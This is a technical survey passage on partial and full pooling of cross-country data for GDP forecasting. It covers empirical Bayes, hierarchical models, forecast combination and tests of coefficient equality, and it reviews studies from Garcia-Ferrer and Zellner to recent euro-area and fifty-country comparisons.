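$$\hat\beta_i^{EB} = w_i\hat\beta_i + (1-w_i)\bar\beta, \qquad w_i = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \sigma_i^2/T_i}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the own-country estimates. Countries with long records and small shocks keep most of their own estimate. With $\omega = 0.1$ and a shock variance of 1, a country with 211 quarters has a weight of 0.68 on its own estimate, and a country with 48 quarters has 0.32. If the second country's shocks have twice the usual standard deviation, its weight falls to 0.11.

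With several coefficients, the weight becomes a matrix:

$$W_i = \Big(I + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{T}\,Q_{iT}^{-1}\,\Omega^{-1}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $\Omega$ contains the variances and covariances of the coefficients across countries. Partial pooling moves a combination of coefficients further towards the average when the country's data determine it less precisely. The derivation assumes that the predictors are strictly exogenous and that the coefficients are unrelated to them. An autoregression violates both assumptions.

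The forecaster also has to estimate $\Omega$. Pesaran and colleagues use the raw spread of the own-country estimates, without Swamy's correction for estimation error. Suppose every country has 48 quarters of data and $\omega$ is 0.1. The raw variance is then about 0.031 instead of 0.010, and the weight on the own-country estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.32. Even if all countries had identical coefficients, the weight would be about one half. The method therefore pools less than it should, but when $\omega$ is 0.1 it still forecasts better than own-country estimation and slightly better than full pooling. Error in the coefficient adds 0.021 to the MSFE with own-country estimation, 0.010 with full pooling, 0.009 with these excessive weights and 0.007 with the right ones.

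### Hierarchical priors and multi-country VARs

Empirical Bayes treats the estimated spread as if it were the true one. A hierarchical Bayesian model also takes account of the uncertainty about it. The model has two levels:

$$y_{it} = \beta_i'x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad \beta_i \sim N(\bar\beta, \Omega)$$

The forecaster adds prior distributions for $\bar\beta$, $\Omega$ and the shock variance. The usual algorithm is a Gibbs sampler, which draws each country's coefficients given the current values of $\bar\beta$ and $\Omega$, then draws new values of $\bar\beta$, $\Omega$ and the shock variance given those coefficients. It repeats these two steps many times. The forecasts average over the draws, so they account for uncertainty about how much countries differ.

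In a test with 500 units, 20 periods and an AR(1) model, Pick and Timmermann found that running an iterative partial-pooling estimator for 1,500 iterations took over 1,000 times as long as estimating separate regressions. Averaging pooled and own-country forecasts took about 3.5 times as long as the separate regressions.

It is also unclear how much the extra work improves accuracy. In dynamic panels with short records, Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu (1999) generally preferred the full hierarchical model to empirical Bayes. Pesaran and colleagues found in their simulations that the hierarchical model's forecasts depended heavily on the choice of priors. This sensitivity is a particular concern for GDP because with thirteen coefficients $\Omega$ has 91 distinct entries, and a panel of 50 countries contains little information about most of them.

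Restrictions are most needed in a panel VAR, where each country's variables can depend on past values of every other country's. With seven countries, three variables and four lags, each equation has 85 coefficients, compared with 13 in a VAR(4) for one country. Canova and Ciccarelli (2004) used such a model to forecast growth in the G7 economies. They split the lag coefficients into a country-specific part and a common part that changes over time. According to Pick and Timmermann, the hierarchical versions of this model often gave particularly accurate forecasts. Zellner and Hong (1989) had already reported gains from shrinkage for 18 countries.

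Many Bayesian VARs use a Minnesota prior, which pulls coefficients towards values that the forecaster fixes in advance, typically zero for most lags. This reduces estimation error without using data from other countries. To test whether pooling helps, a multi-country model with a hierarchical prior should be compared with a single-country Bayesian VAR, because an improvement over an unrestricted VAR could come from shrinkage alone.

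### Averaging pooled and own-country forecasts

Averaging finished forecasts is simpler than shrinking coefficients. Let $w$ be the weight on the own-country forecast and $1-w$ the weight on the pooled one. When the predictors are strictly exogenous and there are many countries, the estimation noise in the first forecast is unrelated to the coefficient differences that distort the second. The average therefore adds

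$$w^2\,\frac{h}{T} + (1-w)^2\Delta$$

to the unavoidable error $\sigma^2$, where $h/T$ is the estimation cost and $\Delta$ the heterogeneity cost. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + h/T}$$

If $\Delta$ and $h/T$ are both 0.03, the weight is one half and the excess error falls to 0.015. If $\Delta$ is 0.12 and $h/T$ is still 0.03, the weight is 0.8 and the excess error is 0.024. In general, the lowest excess error is $w^*h/T$. This relation holds only for the excess over $\sigma^2$, although Pick and Timmermann write it for the whole MSFE. The gains are modest as a share of total error. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and both $\Delta$ and $h/T$ at 0.03, averaging lowers the MSFE by 1.5%.

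The midpoint of the two forecasts often works nearly as well. Its excess error is a quarter of the sum of theirs, so it beats both forecasts whenever the larger of their excess errors is less than three times the smaller. A forecaster with a rough idea of $\Delta$ can often be confident that this condition holds.

When lagged growth is one of the predictors, the errors of the two forecasts can be correlated. Pesaran and colleagues use the jackknife to estimate a correction for this. Their main method uses the same weight for all countries, because weights estimated from one country's short record would be noisy.

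Researchers have also tested weights that differ by country and depend on the current predictors. In one example, the model has an intercept and one predictor, there are 100 quarters of data, the intercepts have a spread of 0.2 across countries, and the slopes are identical. The own-country forecast should get a weight of 0.8 when the predictor is at its average. The weight falls to 0.29 when the predictor is three standard deviations away, as in a deep recession, because errors in the own-country slope then add much more to the forecast error. Empirical Bayes weights do not respond to current conditions in this way.

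### Simulated panels

Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on the same simulated panels they used to test full pooling. The table shows the change in average MSFE relative to own-country estimation, for forecasts made when predictors are one standard deviation from their averages. The combination is a weighted average of the pooled and own-country forecasts, with one estimated weight for all units.

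| What differs | Method | $T=20$ | $T=50$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | Fixed effects | −24.8% | −7.2% | −2.8% |
| Intercepts only | Empirical Bayes | −19.6% | −5.5% | −2.1% |
| Intercepts only | Combination | −19.4% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| Slopes too, moderately | Fixed effects | −5.1% | +12.2% | +16.4% |
| Slopes too, moderately | Empirical Bayes | −15.1% | −3.1% | −0.8% |
| Slopes too, moderately | Combination | −16.8% | −3.6% | −0.9% |
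| Slopes too, widely | Fixed effects | +38.8% | +54.0% | +54.0% |
| Slopes too, widely | Empirical Bayes | −11.9% | −2.3% | −0.5% |
| Slopes too, widely | Combination | −14.5% | −2.5% | −0.5% |

Separate intercepts solve the problem only if countries differ mainly in their intercepts. When slopes vary widely, separate intercepts do about as badly as full pooling at 100 periods, and worse at 20. Empirical Bayes and the combination never had a higher average error than own-country estimation in any of these settings. Most of their gain is gone by 100 periods, though, so a forecaster using a small model and 25 years of a country's quarterly data should expect an improvement of one or two percent at best.

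Weights that vary by unit did best in the hardest case, where slopes differed widely and there were only 20 periods. There they cut the average mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 21.4%. Making one predictor's coefficient correlate with that predictor barely changed the results for empirical Bayes or the combinations.

### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues also tried the methods on two real datasets, neither of which is GDP. The first is quarterly real house-price growth in 362 US metropolitan areas, predicted from each area's own last value and the averages for its neighbours within 100 miles, its region and the country. It has 128 one-quarter-ahead forecasts per area, from 1991 to 2023. The second is monthly inflation in 187 components of the US consumer price index (CPI), with up to 599 forecasts per component. In both cases, they estimate every model on only the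 latest 60 observations.

In the table, the MSFE ratio compares a method's average error with that of separate regressions. The other columns give the share of series for which the method beat separate regressions, was the best of eight methods, or was the worst.

| Data | Method | MSFE ratio | Beat separate | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Separate regressions | 1.00 | – | 1% | 57% |
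| House prices | Full pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 12% | 16% |
| House prices | Fixed effects | 0.94 | 59% | 6% | 25% |
| House prices | Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 19% | 0.3% |
| House prices | Combination | 0.92 | 94% | 16% | 0% |
| CPI components | Separate regressions | 1.00 | – | 1% | 44% |
| CPI components | Full pooling | 0.88 | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| CPI components | Fixed effects | 0.88 | 51% | 0% | 17% |
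| CPI components | Empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 39% | 0% |
| CPI components | Combination | 0.93 | 73% | 13% | 0% |

(For house prices, the published shares for "best" add up to only 69% over all eight methods, so they are less reliable than the other columns.)

Full pooling has about the same average error as partial pooling, but it is less reliable for individual series. For consumer prices, its average error was slightly lower than that of empirical Bayes, yet it was the worst method for 40% of the components. In Diebold–Mariano tests on each component, full pooling was significantly better than separate regressions for 35 components and significantly worse for 60, while empirical Bayes was significantly better for 134 and significantly worse for none. Someone who forecasts all 187 components and cares only about the total squared error could reasonably use either method, but a finance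 ministry that forecasts one country has much more reason to prefer partial pooling.

Gains of this size may not carry over to GDP. Using only the latest 60 observations keeps estimation error high, and many countries have longer quarterly records. American cities also share a central bank, a currency and a mortgage market, so their coefficients may be more alike than those of different countries. The ranking within each table is better evidence than the percentages, because partial pooling did well in both data sets even though they differ a lot in how predictable they are.

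### GDP in the euro area

Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, test partial pooling on GDP itself. They nowcast growth in the 19 countries that then made up the euro area, using the data vintages available at the time. Their predictors include 64 economic and financial series and measures of the tone and volume of news articles. Ordinary least squares would fail with so many predictors, so they use a version of the LASSO, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

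They compare three models. The first shares all coefficients across countries. The second lets each country have its own coefficients on past GDP growth and shares the rest. The third is a separate regression for each country. They nowcast euro-area growth as a weighted sum of the country nowcasts, using the weights that best reproduce past euro-area growth. They also combine nowcasts from the fully pooled model, the separate regressions and a version of the second model for France, Germany, Italy and Spain only.

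The table shows RMSEs for euro-area growth relative to a model that uses only euro-area aggregates. The columns show when each nowcast was made, from two months before the end of the quarter to the end of the quarter.

| Model | 2016–22, 2 months | 1 month | End | 2016–19, 2 months | 1 month | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully pooled | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| Country-specific lags | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.84 |
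| Separate regressions | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Combination | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Over the whole test period, full pooling beats separate regressions at every horizon. Before the pandemic it does far worse, with an end-of-quarter RMSE almost three times as high. The aggregate model's end-of-quarter RMSE was 0.18 for 2016–19 and 3.37 for the full period, so the sixteen quarters before the pandemic account for less than 0.2% of its total squared error. The full-period results therefore almost entirely test forecasting during and after one enormous shock that hit all 19 countries together.

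A gain from pooling during such a shock fits the theory, since errors in slopes estimated from one country's data matter most when predictors are far from their averages. The poor results in calm years are harder to explain. Country-specific lags helped somewhat at the two later dates, but both panel models give all 19 countries the same intercept. Much of the error could come from lasting differences in growth between countries, or from the large influence of volatile economies such as Ireland on the shared coefficients. Babii and colleagues did not test a model with country intercepts and shared slopes, which would help separate these explanations.

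The choice of countries also mattered. In 2016–19, a fully pooled model of only the four largest economies had a relative RMSE of 0.82 at the end of the quarter, compared with 2.17 for all 19 countries. Over the full period, the 19-country model was better, at 0.66 compared with 0.81.

The next table shows results for each country separately, which avoids having to choose how to combine them. Each value is the fully pooled model's end-of-quarter RMSE divided by that of the separate regression, so values below 1 favour pooling.

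| Country | 2016–22 | 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.74 | 2.50 |
| Spain | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| Italy | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| Finland | 1.89 | 1.25 |
| Ireland | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Lithuania | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Slovenia | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Median of 19 countries | 0.90 | 1.31 |

Pooling lowered the forecast error in 43 of 57 combinations of country and horizon over the full period, but in only 24 of 57 before the pandemic. In those calmer years, pooling worked worst for large economies, while forecasts for Slovenia, Lithuania and Ireland improved. One would expect this pattern if estimates from a country's own data are noisier for volatile economies, but sixteen quarters per country are too few to be sure.

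Separate regressions can quickly become more accurate than a pooled model as records get longer. Babii and colleagues simulated 20 units with 500 candidate predictors, let the intercepts and one slope differ widely across units, and scored forecasts of the average across units. The mean squared error of separate regressions was 4% higher than the pooled model's with 35 periods of data, but 31% lower with 100.

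They also fitted Bayesian VARs with a Minnesota prior to individual countries' data, using seven variables. For 2016–19, the VARs' euro-area nowcasts had relative RMSEs of 0.79 to 0.85, much lower than those of either 19-country panel. For the full period, the VARs' relative RMSEs were 0.70, 0.95 and 1.03 as the quarter progressed, so the panels were still more accurate, especially at the later dates. Because the VARs used far fewer predictors, the comparison is an imperfect test of what pooling adds to shrinkage.

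The combination did well in both periods. At the end of the quarter, its relative RMSE was 0.72 with the pandemic included and 0.73 without it, while full pooling had 0.66 and 2.17. The combination's weights limited the effect of the pooled model's errors in calm years and kept much of its benefit in the crisis. However, Babii and colleagues chose the three component models after seeing where each performed best, so a forecaster in 2016 could not have picked them with the same confidence. They report similar results for other sets of models, which makes it less likely that the choice alone explains the result.

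## Early tests on international growth rates

Economists began testing pooled forecasts of GDP almost forty years before the euro-area nowcasts. Garcia-Ferrer, Highfield and colleagues (1987), in *Macroeconomic forecasting using pooled international data*, asked whether forecasters could use the links between national economies to predict output growth. Co-author Arnold Zellner, a Bayesian econometrician at the University of Chicago, continued to study the question over the next decade. At the time, a research effort called Project Link was joining large structural models of national economies into one world model. Garcia-Ferrer and colleagues instead used a simple equation for one variable.

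### Nine countries, then eighteen

Their equation for annual growth in country $i$ was an AR(3) with leading indicators, which are series that tend to move before output does:

$$y_{it} = \beta_{0i} + \beta_{1i}y_{i,t-1} + \beta_{2i}y_{i,t-2} + \beta_{3i}y_{i,t-3} + \beta_{4i}M_{i,t-1} + \beta_{5i}S_{i,t-1} + \beta_{6i}S_{i,t-2} + \beta_{7i}W_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $M$ is growth in the real money supply, $S$ is growth in real stock prices and $W$ is the median of $S$ across countries. Zellner later explained these choices in *Econometric and Statistical Data Mining, Prediction and Policy-Making*. Three lags let growth move in cycles. Money and stock prices had led the business cycle in pre-war data for France, Germany, Britain and the United States. $W$ represented shocks that affected every economy.

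Garcia-Ferrer and colleagues forecast growth one year at a time from 1974 to 1981 for eight European countries and the United States. They estimated the equation separately for each country and compared its forecasts with those of three naive rules and an AR(3) without the indicators. Its RMSEs were reasonably good by comparison, and shrinkage improved the forecasts for many countries. These mechanical forecasts also compared well with those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose staff used elaborate models and adjusted the results by judgement.

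Annual data gave pooling an unusually good chance to improve forecasts. The equation has eight coefficients, and if the data start in 1951, three lags leave about 20 usable years by 1973 to estimate them. By the small-sample formula $K/(T-K-1)$, estimation error then adds 8/11, or 0.73, to a shock variance of 1. Pooling nine independent countries with identical coefficients would cut the MSFE by 39%, compared with at most about 12% in the earlier example with thirteen coefficients and 100 quarters.

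Eight years is a short test period, however, and it included two oil shocks that hit all nine countries. Zellner and Hong (1989), in *Forecasting international growth rates using Bayesian shrinkage and other procedures*, therefore extended the test period to 1984 and added nine more countries. They also added the current year's world growth, measured as the median across countries, to each country's equation. Since that figure isn't known in advance, they used a forecast of it from a separate equation. This version's forecasts were somewhat better than the original's under various kinds of shrinkage.

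Garcia-Ferrer and colleagues had found that the AR(3) with leading indicators performed best overall among their fixed-coefficient models. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Pooled International Data*, Mittnik (1990) re-examined this specification with state-space methods, which describe a series through a small number of underlying variables. He found that a smaller model with no autoregressive part generally forecast better.

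The same arithmetic makes this result plausible. With 20 years of data, dropping three of eight coefficients lowers the estimation-error term from 0.73 to 0.36, which would reduce the own-country MSFE by 21% if the lags had no predictive value. A pooled model that beats an eight-coefficient own-country model might therefore lose to a five-coefficient one. Tests of pooling need to include the best small model for each country, as well as the same equation estimated separately.

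### Turning points and world growth

Zellner and his co-authors also tried to predict when growth would change direction. They defined a downturn as a fall in growth after a year in which growth was higher than in each of the previous two years, and an upturn as a rise after a year in which it was lower than in both. In a 1991 paper, Zellner, Hong and Min predicted about 70% of 158 cases correctly for 18 countries. Milton Friedman then challenged them to repeat the exercise on more data, in case they had been lucky.

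Zellner and Min (1998) responded in *Forecasting Turning Points in Countries' Output Growth Rates* with revised data and 211 cases. Their models had fixed coefficients, coefficients that changed over time, or estimates that gave recent years more weight, and each was run with and without world growth. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts when the models were estimated separately for each country and when the data were fully pooled.

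| Model | Separate, 1974–86 | Pooled, 1974–86 | Separate, 1974–90 | Pooled, 1974–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing coefficients | 77 | 74 | 64 | 74 |
| Changing coefficients, world growth | 82 | 80 | 69 | 78 |
| Recent years weighted | 72 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Recent years weighted, world growth | 76 | 81 | 67 | 79 |
| Fixed coefficients | 74 | 75 | 64 | 74 |
| Fixed coefficients, world growth | 72 | 79 | 72 | 80 |

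In the original data, pooling raised the average score by only two percentage points and made the models with changing coefficients slightly worse. In the longer, revised data, pooling improved all six models, by nine points on average. Always predicting a change of direction would have been right in 64% of the 211 cases, and some of the separate models did no better.

Even if all 211 cases were independent, each percentage would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The uncertainty is larger because the cases come from 17 years, and growth in many countries turned in the same years. The scores also don't measure the size of errors. A forecast of 0.1% growth when the economy shrinks by 4% counts as correct if growth was 2% the year before.

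Including world growth raised the pooled scores by about five points in both data sets. It mattered even more when Zellner and Tobias (1998), in *A Note on Aggregation, Disaggregation and Forecasting Performance*, forecast the median growth rate of the 18 countries. They compared the forecast from a single equation for the median with the median of the forecasts from fully pooled equations for individual countries. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points.

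| Model | 1974–84 | 1981–95 |
|---|---|---|
| One equation for the median | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Pooled country equations | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Pooled country equations with world growth | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Without world growth, the pooled equations were less accurate than the single equation, despite using many more observations. Errors specific to one country largely cancel in a median, so most of the remaining error comes from misjudging the movement that countries share. Pooling makes the coefficients more precise, but it doesn't add a missing predictor. With world growth included, the pooled equations had an MSFE 37% lower than the single equation's in the first period and 26% lower in the second. Zellner and Tobias did not run separate country equations with world growth, so their results don't show how much of that improvement came from pooling.

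### Unequal coefficients and better forecasts

The studies described so far did not settle whether the 18 countries were alike enough to share coefficients. Hoogstrate, Palm and Pfann (2000), in *Pooling in Dynamic Panel-Data Models*, tested this formally, using the same family of growth equations and post-war data for 18 OECD countries. They estimated the equations separately for each country and with the data pooled, each time using both ordinary least squares and generalised least squares (GLS), which accounts for the correlation between different countries' errors in the same year.

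The tests rejected pooling once they allowed for that correlation. Yet the pooled generalized least squares (GLS) forecasts were more accurate than the separate GLS forecasts and than both the pooled and the separate ordinary least squares forecasts.

A test of equal coefficients looks for evidence that countries differ at all, whereas a forecaster needs to know whether they differ by more than the error in estimating each country separately. The earlier worked example, with standardised predictors, independent countries and a known shock variance of 1, makes the gap between these questions measurable. The test adds up the squared distances between each country's estimates and their average:

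$$S = T\sum_i (\hat\beta_i - \bar\beta)'(\hat\beta_i - \bar\beta)$$

If all countries have the same coefficients, $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K(N-1)$ degrees of freedom, which is 136 for eight coefficients and 18 countries. $S$ then averages 136 and exceeds 164 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects equality when $S$ is above 164.

Now let the true coefficients vary across countries with standard deviation $\omega$. The average of $S$ becomes

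$$136\,(1 + T\omega^2)$$

By the break-even formula of Pesaran and colleagues, pooling gives better forecasts in this example as long as $T\omega^2$ is below 1, which corresponds to an average $S$ below 272. Suppose a forecaster calculates $S = 200$. The p-value is about 0.0003, so the test strongly rejects equal coefficients. But the implied estimate of $T\omega^2$ is $200/136 - 1$, or 0.47, which means that the differences between countries add less than half as much forecast error as estimating each country separately would. The forecaster should therefore pool the data even though the test rejects equality.

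When countries differ moderately, the test is likely to reject equality even though pooling improves forecasts. With 25 years of data and $\omega = 0.14$, the test rejects equality about 95% of the time, while pooling lowers the expected MSFE by about 11%. Adding countries makes the test better at detecting small differences but does not change how large the differences must be before pooling makes forecasts worse, so this conflict is more common in larger panels.

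Statisticians have also designed tests that allow for this trade-off. Wallace and others developed them around 1970, and McElroy extended them to correlated errors in 1977. They ask whether a restriction such as equal coefficients lowers the mean squared error, and the answer depends heavily on how strict the criterion is. In the example, the critical values are:

| Hypothesis | Reject when $S$ exceeds |
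|---|---|
| All countries have equal coefficients | 164 |
| Pooling makes no combination of coefficients less accurate | 165 |
| Pooling does not raise the average squared forecast error | 321 |

The strict criterion in the middle row is almost as demanding as equality, because one country that pooling serves badly is enough to violate it. The criterion in the last row is the relevant one for a forecaster who cares about average accuracy.

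Hoogstrate and colleagues rejected the criteria for pooling as well as equality, so the difference between the hypotheses may not fully explain their result. Another possible reason is the covariance matrix that GLS requires, which has 171 distinct entries for 18 countries. Post-war annual data provide only about 40 observations per country. Even with directly observed errors, the inverse of a matrix estimated from 40 years would be too large by a factor of 1.9 on average. Using this inverse without correction roughly multiplies the test statistic by the same factor, so a statistic that should average 136 would average about 260, far beyond the 5% limit, even if the countries were identical.

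Mark and Sul (2011) examined a similar puzzle in exchange rates. Pooled regressions with fixed effects had often produced better forecasts than separate regressions, even when the data should not have been pooled according to econometric theory. Mark and Sul, too, attribute this to the limited length of real samples. Pesaran and colleagues have since proposed a "forecast poolability test" that forecasters can run before choosing a method.

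### What GLS adds

The success of pooled GLS over pooled ordinary least squares needs a separate explanation, since both use one set of coefficients for all countries. If $X_t$ holds all the countries' predictors in year $t$, with one row per country, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their errors, the GLS estimate is

$$\tilde\beta_{GLS} = \Big(\sum_t X_t'\Sigma^{-1}X_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t X_t'\Sigma^{-1}y_t$$

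Weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the estimate rely less on movements shared by all countries and more on the differences between them, which common shocks obscure less. Suppose the errors of any two of the 18 countries have a correlation of 0.3. GLS with a known $\Sigma$ then reduces the variance of the pooled coefficient by 26% for a predictor uncorrelated across countries. For a predictor identical everywhere, such as world stock prices, GLS brings no improvement when all countries have the same error variance.

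That gain in precision probably matters little for forecasts, because pooling has already removed most of the estimation error. GLS's weighting of countries may matter more. It divides by the error variance, which largely removes the extra weight that pooled least squares gives to volatile economies such as Ireland.

### When the advantage fades

Hoogstrate and colleagues also showed, in theory and in simulations, that the superiority of pooled forecasts in small samples can deteriorate as the sample grows. In an eight-coefficient model with many independent countries and $\omega = 0.2$, the small-sample formula gives these changes in MSFE:

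| Years of data per country | Estimation cost | Heterogeneity cost | Change from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.32 | −24% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −4% |
| 34 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 45 | 0.22 | 0.32 | +8% |

A forecaster with 20 usable observations in 1973 would have reached break-even in 1987. Pooling was therefore easier to justify in the period covered by the early tests than it would be now with the same annual model.

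The turning-point results seem to contradict this, since pooling had a larger advantage in the test that ran to 1990. But Zellner and Min had also switched to revised data, so comparing the two sets of scores does not isolate the effect of a longer record. Longer records also help less if coefficients change. The formula treats observations from 1955 and 1985 as equally informative about 1990, although exchange-rate regimes and monetary policy, among other things, had changed in between.

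### A common model for 15 countries

Gavin and Theodorou (2005), in *A common model approach to macroeconomics*, used forecasting to ask whether industrial economies share one model. They fitted a simple common VAR to 15 OECD countries, using a small set of standard macroeconomic variables and leaving out country-specific shocks. They concluded that the results strongly supported the idea that many industrial countries have similar dynamics.

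How similar countries must be for pooling to help depends on how much data each country has. In the example with 25 years of data, pooling lowered the MSFE by 11% with $\omega = 0.14$. A coefficient that averages 0.4 would then lie between about 0.1 and 0.7 in 95% of countries, which few economists would call a common model. With 100 quarters per country, the simple break-even formula requires $\omega$ below 0.1, which narrows that range to between 0.2 and 0.6. A successful pooled forecast is therefore stronger evidence that economies are similar when each country's own model had plenty of data.

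## A fifty-country comparison of model types

The early studies each tested pooling on one family of equations. *US GDP Forecasts Without US Data?* (Fen and Undavia, 2024) compares linear, structural and machine-learning models on the same target. Fen and Undavia conclude that pooling improves almost all of these models and helps flexible ones the most. The paper is a revision of their 2022 paper, which had the same main results.

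### Design

Fen and Undavia mainly forecast US GDP growth, one to five quarters ahead. They estimate each model once on US data and once on pooled data from about 50 countries, then test both versions on the 46 US quarters from the end of 2008 to the start of 2020. The estimation data run from 1951 to the third quarter of 2008 and include 231 US quarters, or 211 without the 20 used for validation. The US supplies only 8% of the 2,581 pooled observations.

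Fen and Undavia used a LASSO on the validation data to pick the three variables in their VARs, and gave the same variables to the machine-learning models. The DSGE model needs about a dozen series, which they found for only 27 countries. Pooling here means full pooling, with one set of parameters for all countries. They also tried giving their neural network each country's GDP per capita so that forecasts could vary with income, but this did not improve accuracy.

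The two machine-learning methods are a recurrent neural network and automated machine learning (AutoML). The network has about 17,000 coefficients and processes the quarters in order, carrying forward a summary of earlier ones. AutoML is software that fits many kinds of model and keeps the one that is most accurate in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on most of the training data and tests it on the rest. AutoML may keep a different kind of model for each horizon and each data set.

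Fen and Undavia also include a factor model estimated only on US data. It condenses 248 series into five to eight components and adds the latest GDP growth. Few other countries publish enough long series for such a model.

### Average errors for the United States

Fen and Undavia publish an RMSE for each of five horizons. The averages below are simple means of these, in percentage points of growth, apparently at annual rates. The last column compares each pooled model with the US factor model, whose average RMSE is 2.55.

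| Model | Coefficients | Own-country RMSE | Pooled RMSE | Change from pooling | Pooled model against factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE, no priors | over 45 | 4.28 | 3.20 | −25% | +25% |
| Recurrent neural network | about 17,000 | 3.27 | 2.52 | −23% | −1% |
| VAR(4) | 13 | 3.06 | 2.54 | −17% | 0% |
| AR(2) | 3 | 2.94 | 2.66 | −10% | +4% |
| AutoML | varies | 2.61 | 2.42 | −7% | −5% |

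(For the DSGE model, Fen and Undavia themselves report an average reduction of about 24%.)

The table only partly supports the claim that more flexible models gain more from pooling. The three-coefficient AR(2) does gain less than the VAR(4), which gains less than the DSGE model and the network. But the network gains slightly less than the DSGE model, despite having several hundred times as many coefficients, and AutoML gains the least, even though it can choose among very flexible models.

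The gains track each model's error on US data alone much more closely. The table lists the models from highest to lowest US-only error, and the percentage gains fall in the same order. This is partly arithmetic, because all the pooled models except the DSGE model have average errors between 2.42 and 2.66, so a model with a higher US-only error has a larger drop to that range. In the 2022 version, Fen and Undavia acknowledge that part of the DSGE gain came from a weak US-only baseline. On a conference poster, they describe the US-only network as unusable.

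### Repairing a bad model and improving on a good one

A forecaster with an unusable model can switch models instead of adding foreign data. Replacing the US-only network with the US factor model lowers the average RMSE from 3.27 to 2.55, and training the network on data pooled across countries lowers it to 2.52. Switching models therefore achieves about 96% of the improvement from pooling, at least in the US, where the factor model has 248 series.

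Only pooled AutoML beats the factor model by a noticeable margin. The pooled VAR(4) ties with the factor model, and the pooled AR(2) does worse. In a regression of actual growth on the forecasts from AutoML, the factor model and two other models, the coefficient on the AutoML forecast is clearly significant one and two quarters ahead. The AutoML forecast therefore seems to contain information that the factor model lacks, at least at short horizons.

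Choosing the factor model as the benchmark involves some hindsight, since nobody in 2008 knew it would be the best US-only model. AutoML avoids this problem because the software chooses a model for each data set before the test begins. Fen and Undavia warn on the poster that the US-only and pooled AutoML results are not directly comparable, since one may come from decision trees and the other from a neural network. This matters when measuring how more data affect a given model. But a forecaster would pick a model that suits the data anyway, so for forecasting, the 7% difference between the two AutoML results is probably the best single estimate in the study. The difference is statistically significant only at the first two horizons.

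The cross-validation that AutoML uses to choose a model could favour overly flexible models in the pooled data. If the software holds out France in the last quarter of 2001 but trains on Germany in the same quarter, the held-out observation is not really new, because the same shock hit both economies. A bias towards flexible models would make pooling look worse than it is, because the test quarters come later for every country and the training data therefore includes no country's results from those quarters.

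Shrinkage, which pulls a model's coefficients towards fixed values, is another way to reduce overfitting. The 2024 version describes a Bayesian VAR of this kind, estimated on US data, among its baselines. It would be the most useful comparison for the VAR(4), but the main results table has no figures for it. The equivalent figure is available for the DSGE model, which has an average RMSE of 2.83 when estimated on US data alone with the priors that Smets and Wouters used. These priors cut the error by 34%, compared with 25% for pooling.

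### Forecasting every country

The US has by far the longest record in the panel, so it should need pooling least. Fen and Undavia also forecast every country with three linear models and average the RMSEs across countries. The figures in the table below are again means over five horizons, calculated from their results.

| Model | Own-country RMSE | Pooled RMSE | Change from pooling | Pooled model against own-country VAR(1) |
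|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | 5.44 | 5.07 | −7% | −3% |
| VAR(1) | 5.20 | 5.00 | −4% | −4% |
| VAR(4) | 7.97 | 4.97 | −38% | −4% |

The own-country VAR(4) has too many coefficients to forecast well from samples this short. Estimating its thirteen coefficients from 48 quarters adds 38% to the MSFE, according to the small-sample formula $K/(T-K-1)$. With 20 quarters the MSFE more than triples, so a few countries with very short records could produce much of the 38% reduction in RMSE.

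Dropping three of the four lags, without using any foreign data, lowers the average error from 7.97 to 5.20. Pooling then lowers it to 4.97. Over nine-tenths of the VAR(4)'s improvement therefore comes from correcting for the extra lags. Fen and Undavia say they chose four lags by cross-validation, but four is clearly too many for the typical country's own data. A fair own-country benchmark would use a number of lags chosen separately for each country.

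The best pooled model beats the best own-country model by about 4%, or roughly 9% in MSFE. This is an average over countries with very different volatility, so pooling could still make forecasts worse for many of them, as in the consumer-price data of Pesaran and colleagues.

The VAR(1) gains less from pooling than the AR(2), even though it has one more coefficient. As in the US results, the model with the lower own-country error gains less.

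### More than estimation error can explain

The theory puts an upper limit on these gains. If all countries had identical, unchanging coefficients, pooling could remove the estimation cost and nothing else, so the RMSE would fall by at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + K/(T-K-1)}}$$

The next table compares this limit with the actual reductions, using 231 quarters for the US and 48 for the average country.

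| Model | Target | Largest reduction from removing estimation error | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | US | 1% | 10% |
| VAR(4) | US | 3% | 17% |
| AR(2) | All countries | 3% | 7% |
| VAR(1) | All countries | 4% | 4% |
| VAR(4) | All countries | 15% | 38% |

The limits apply to one-quarter-ahead forecasts in an average quarter, and estimation error matters more at longer horizons and in recessions. They could easily be off by a factor of two, but the actual reduction for the US AR(2) is more than ten times the limit. The AR(2) also gained more in the US than in the average country. If estimation error were the only cause, it would have gained less in the US, which has several times as much data.

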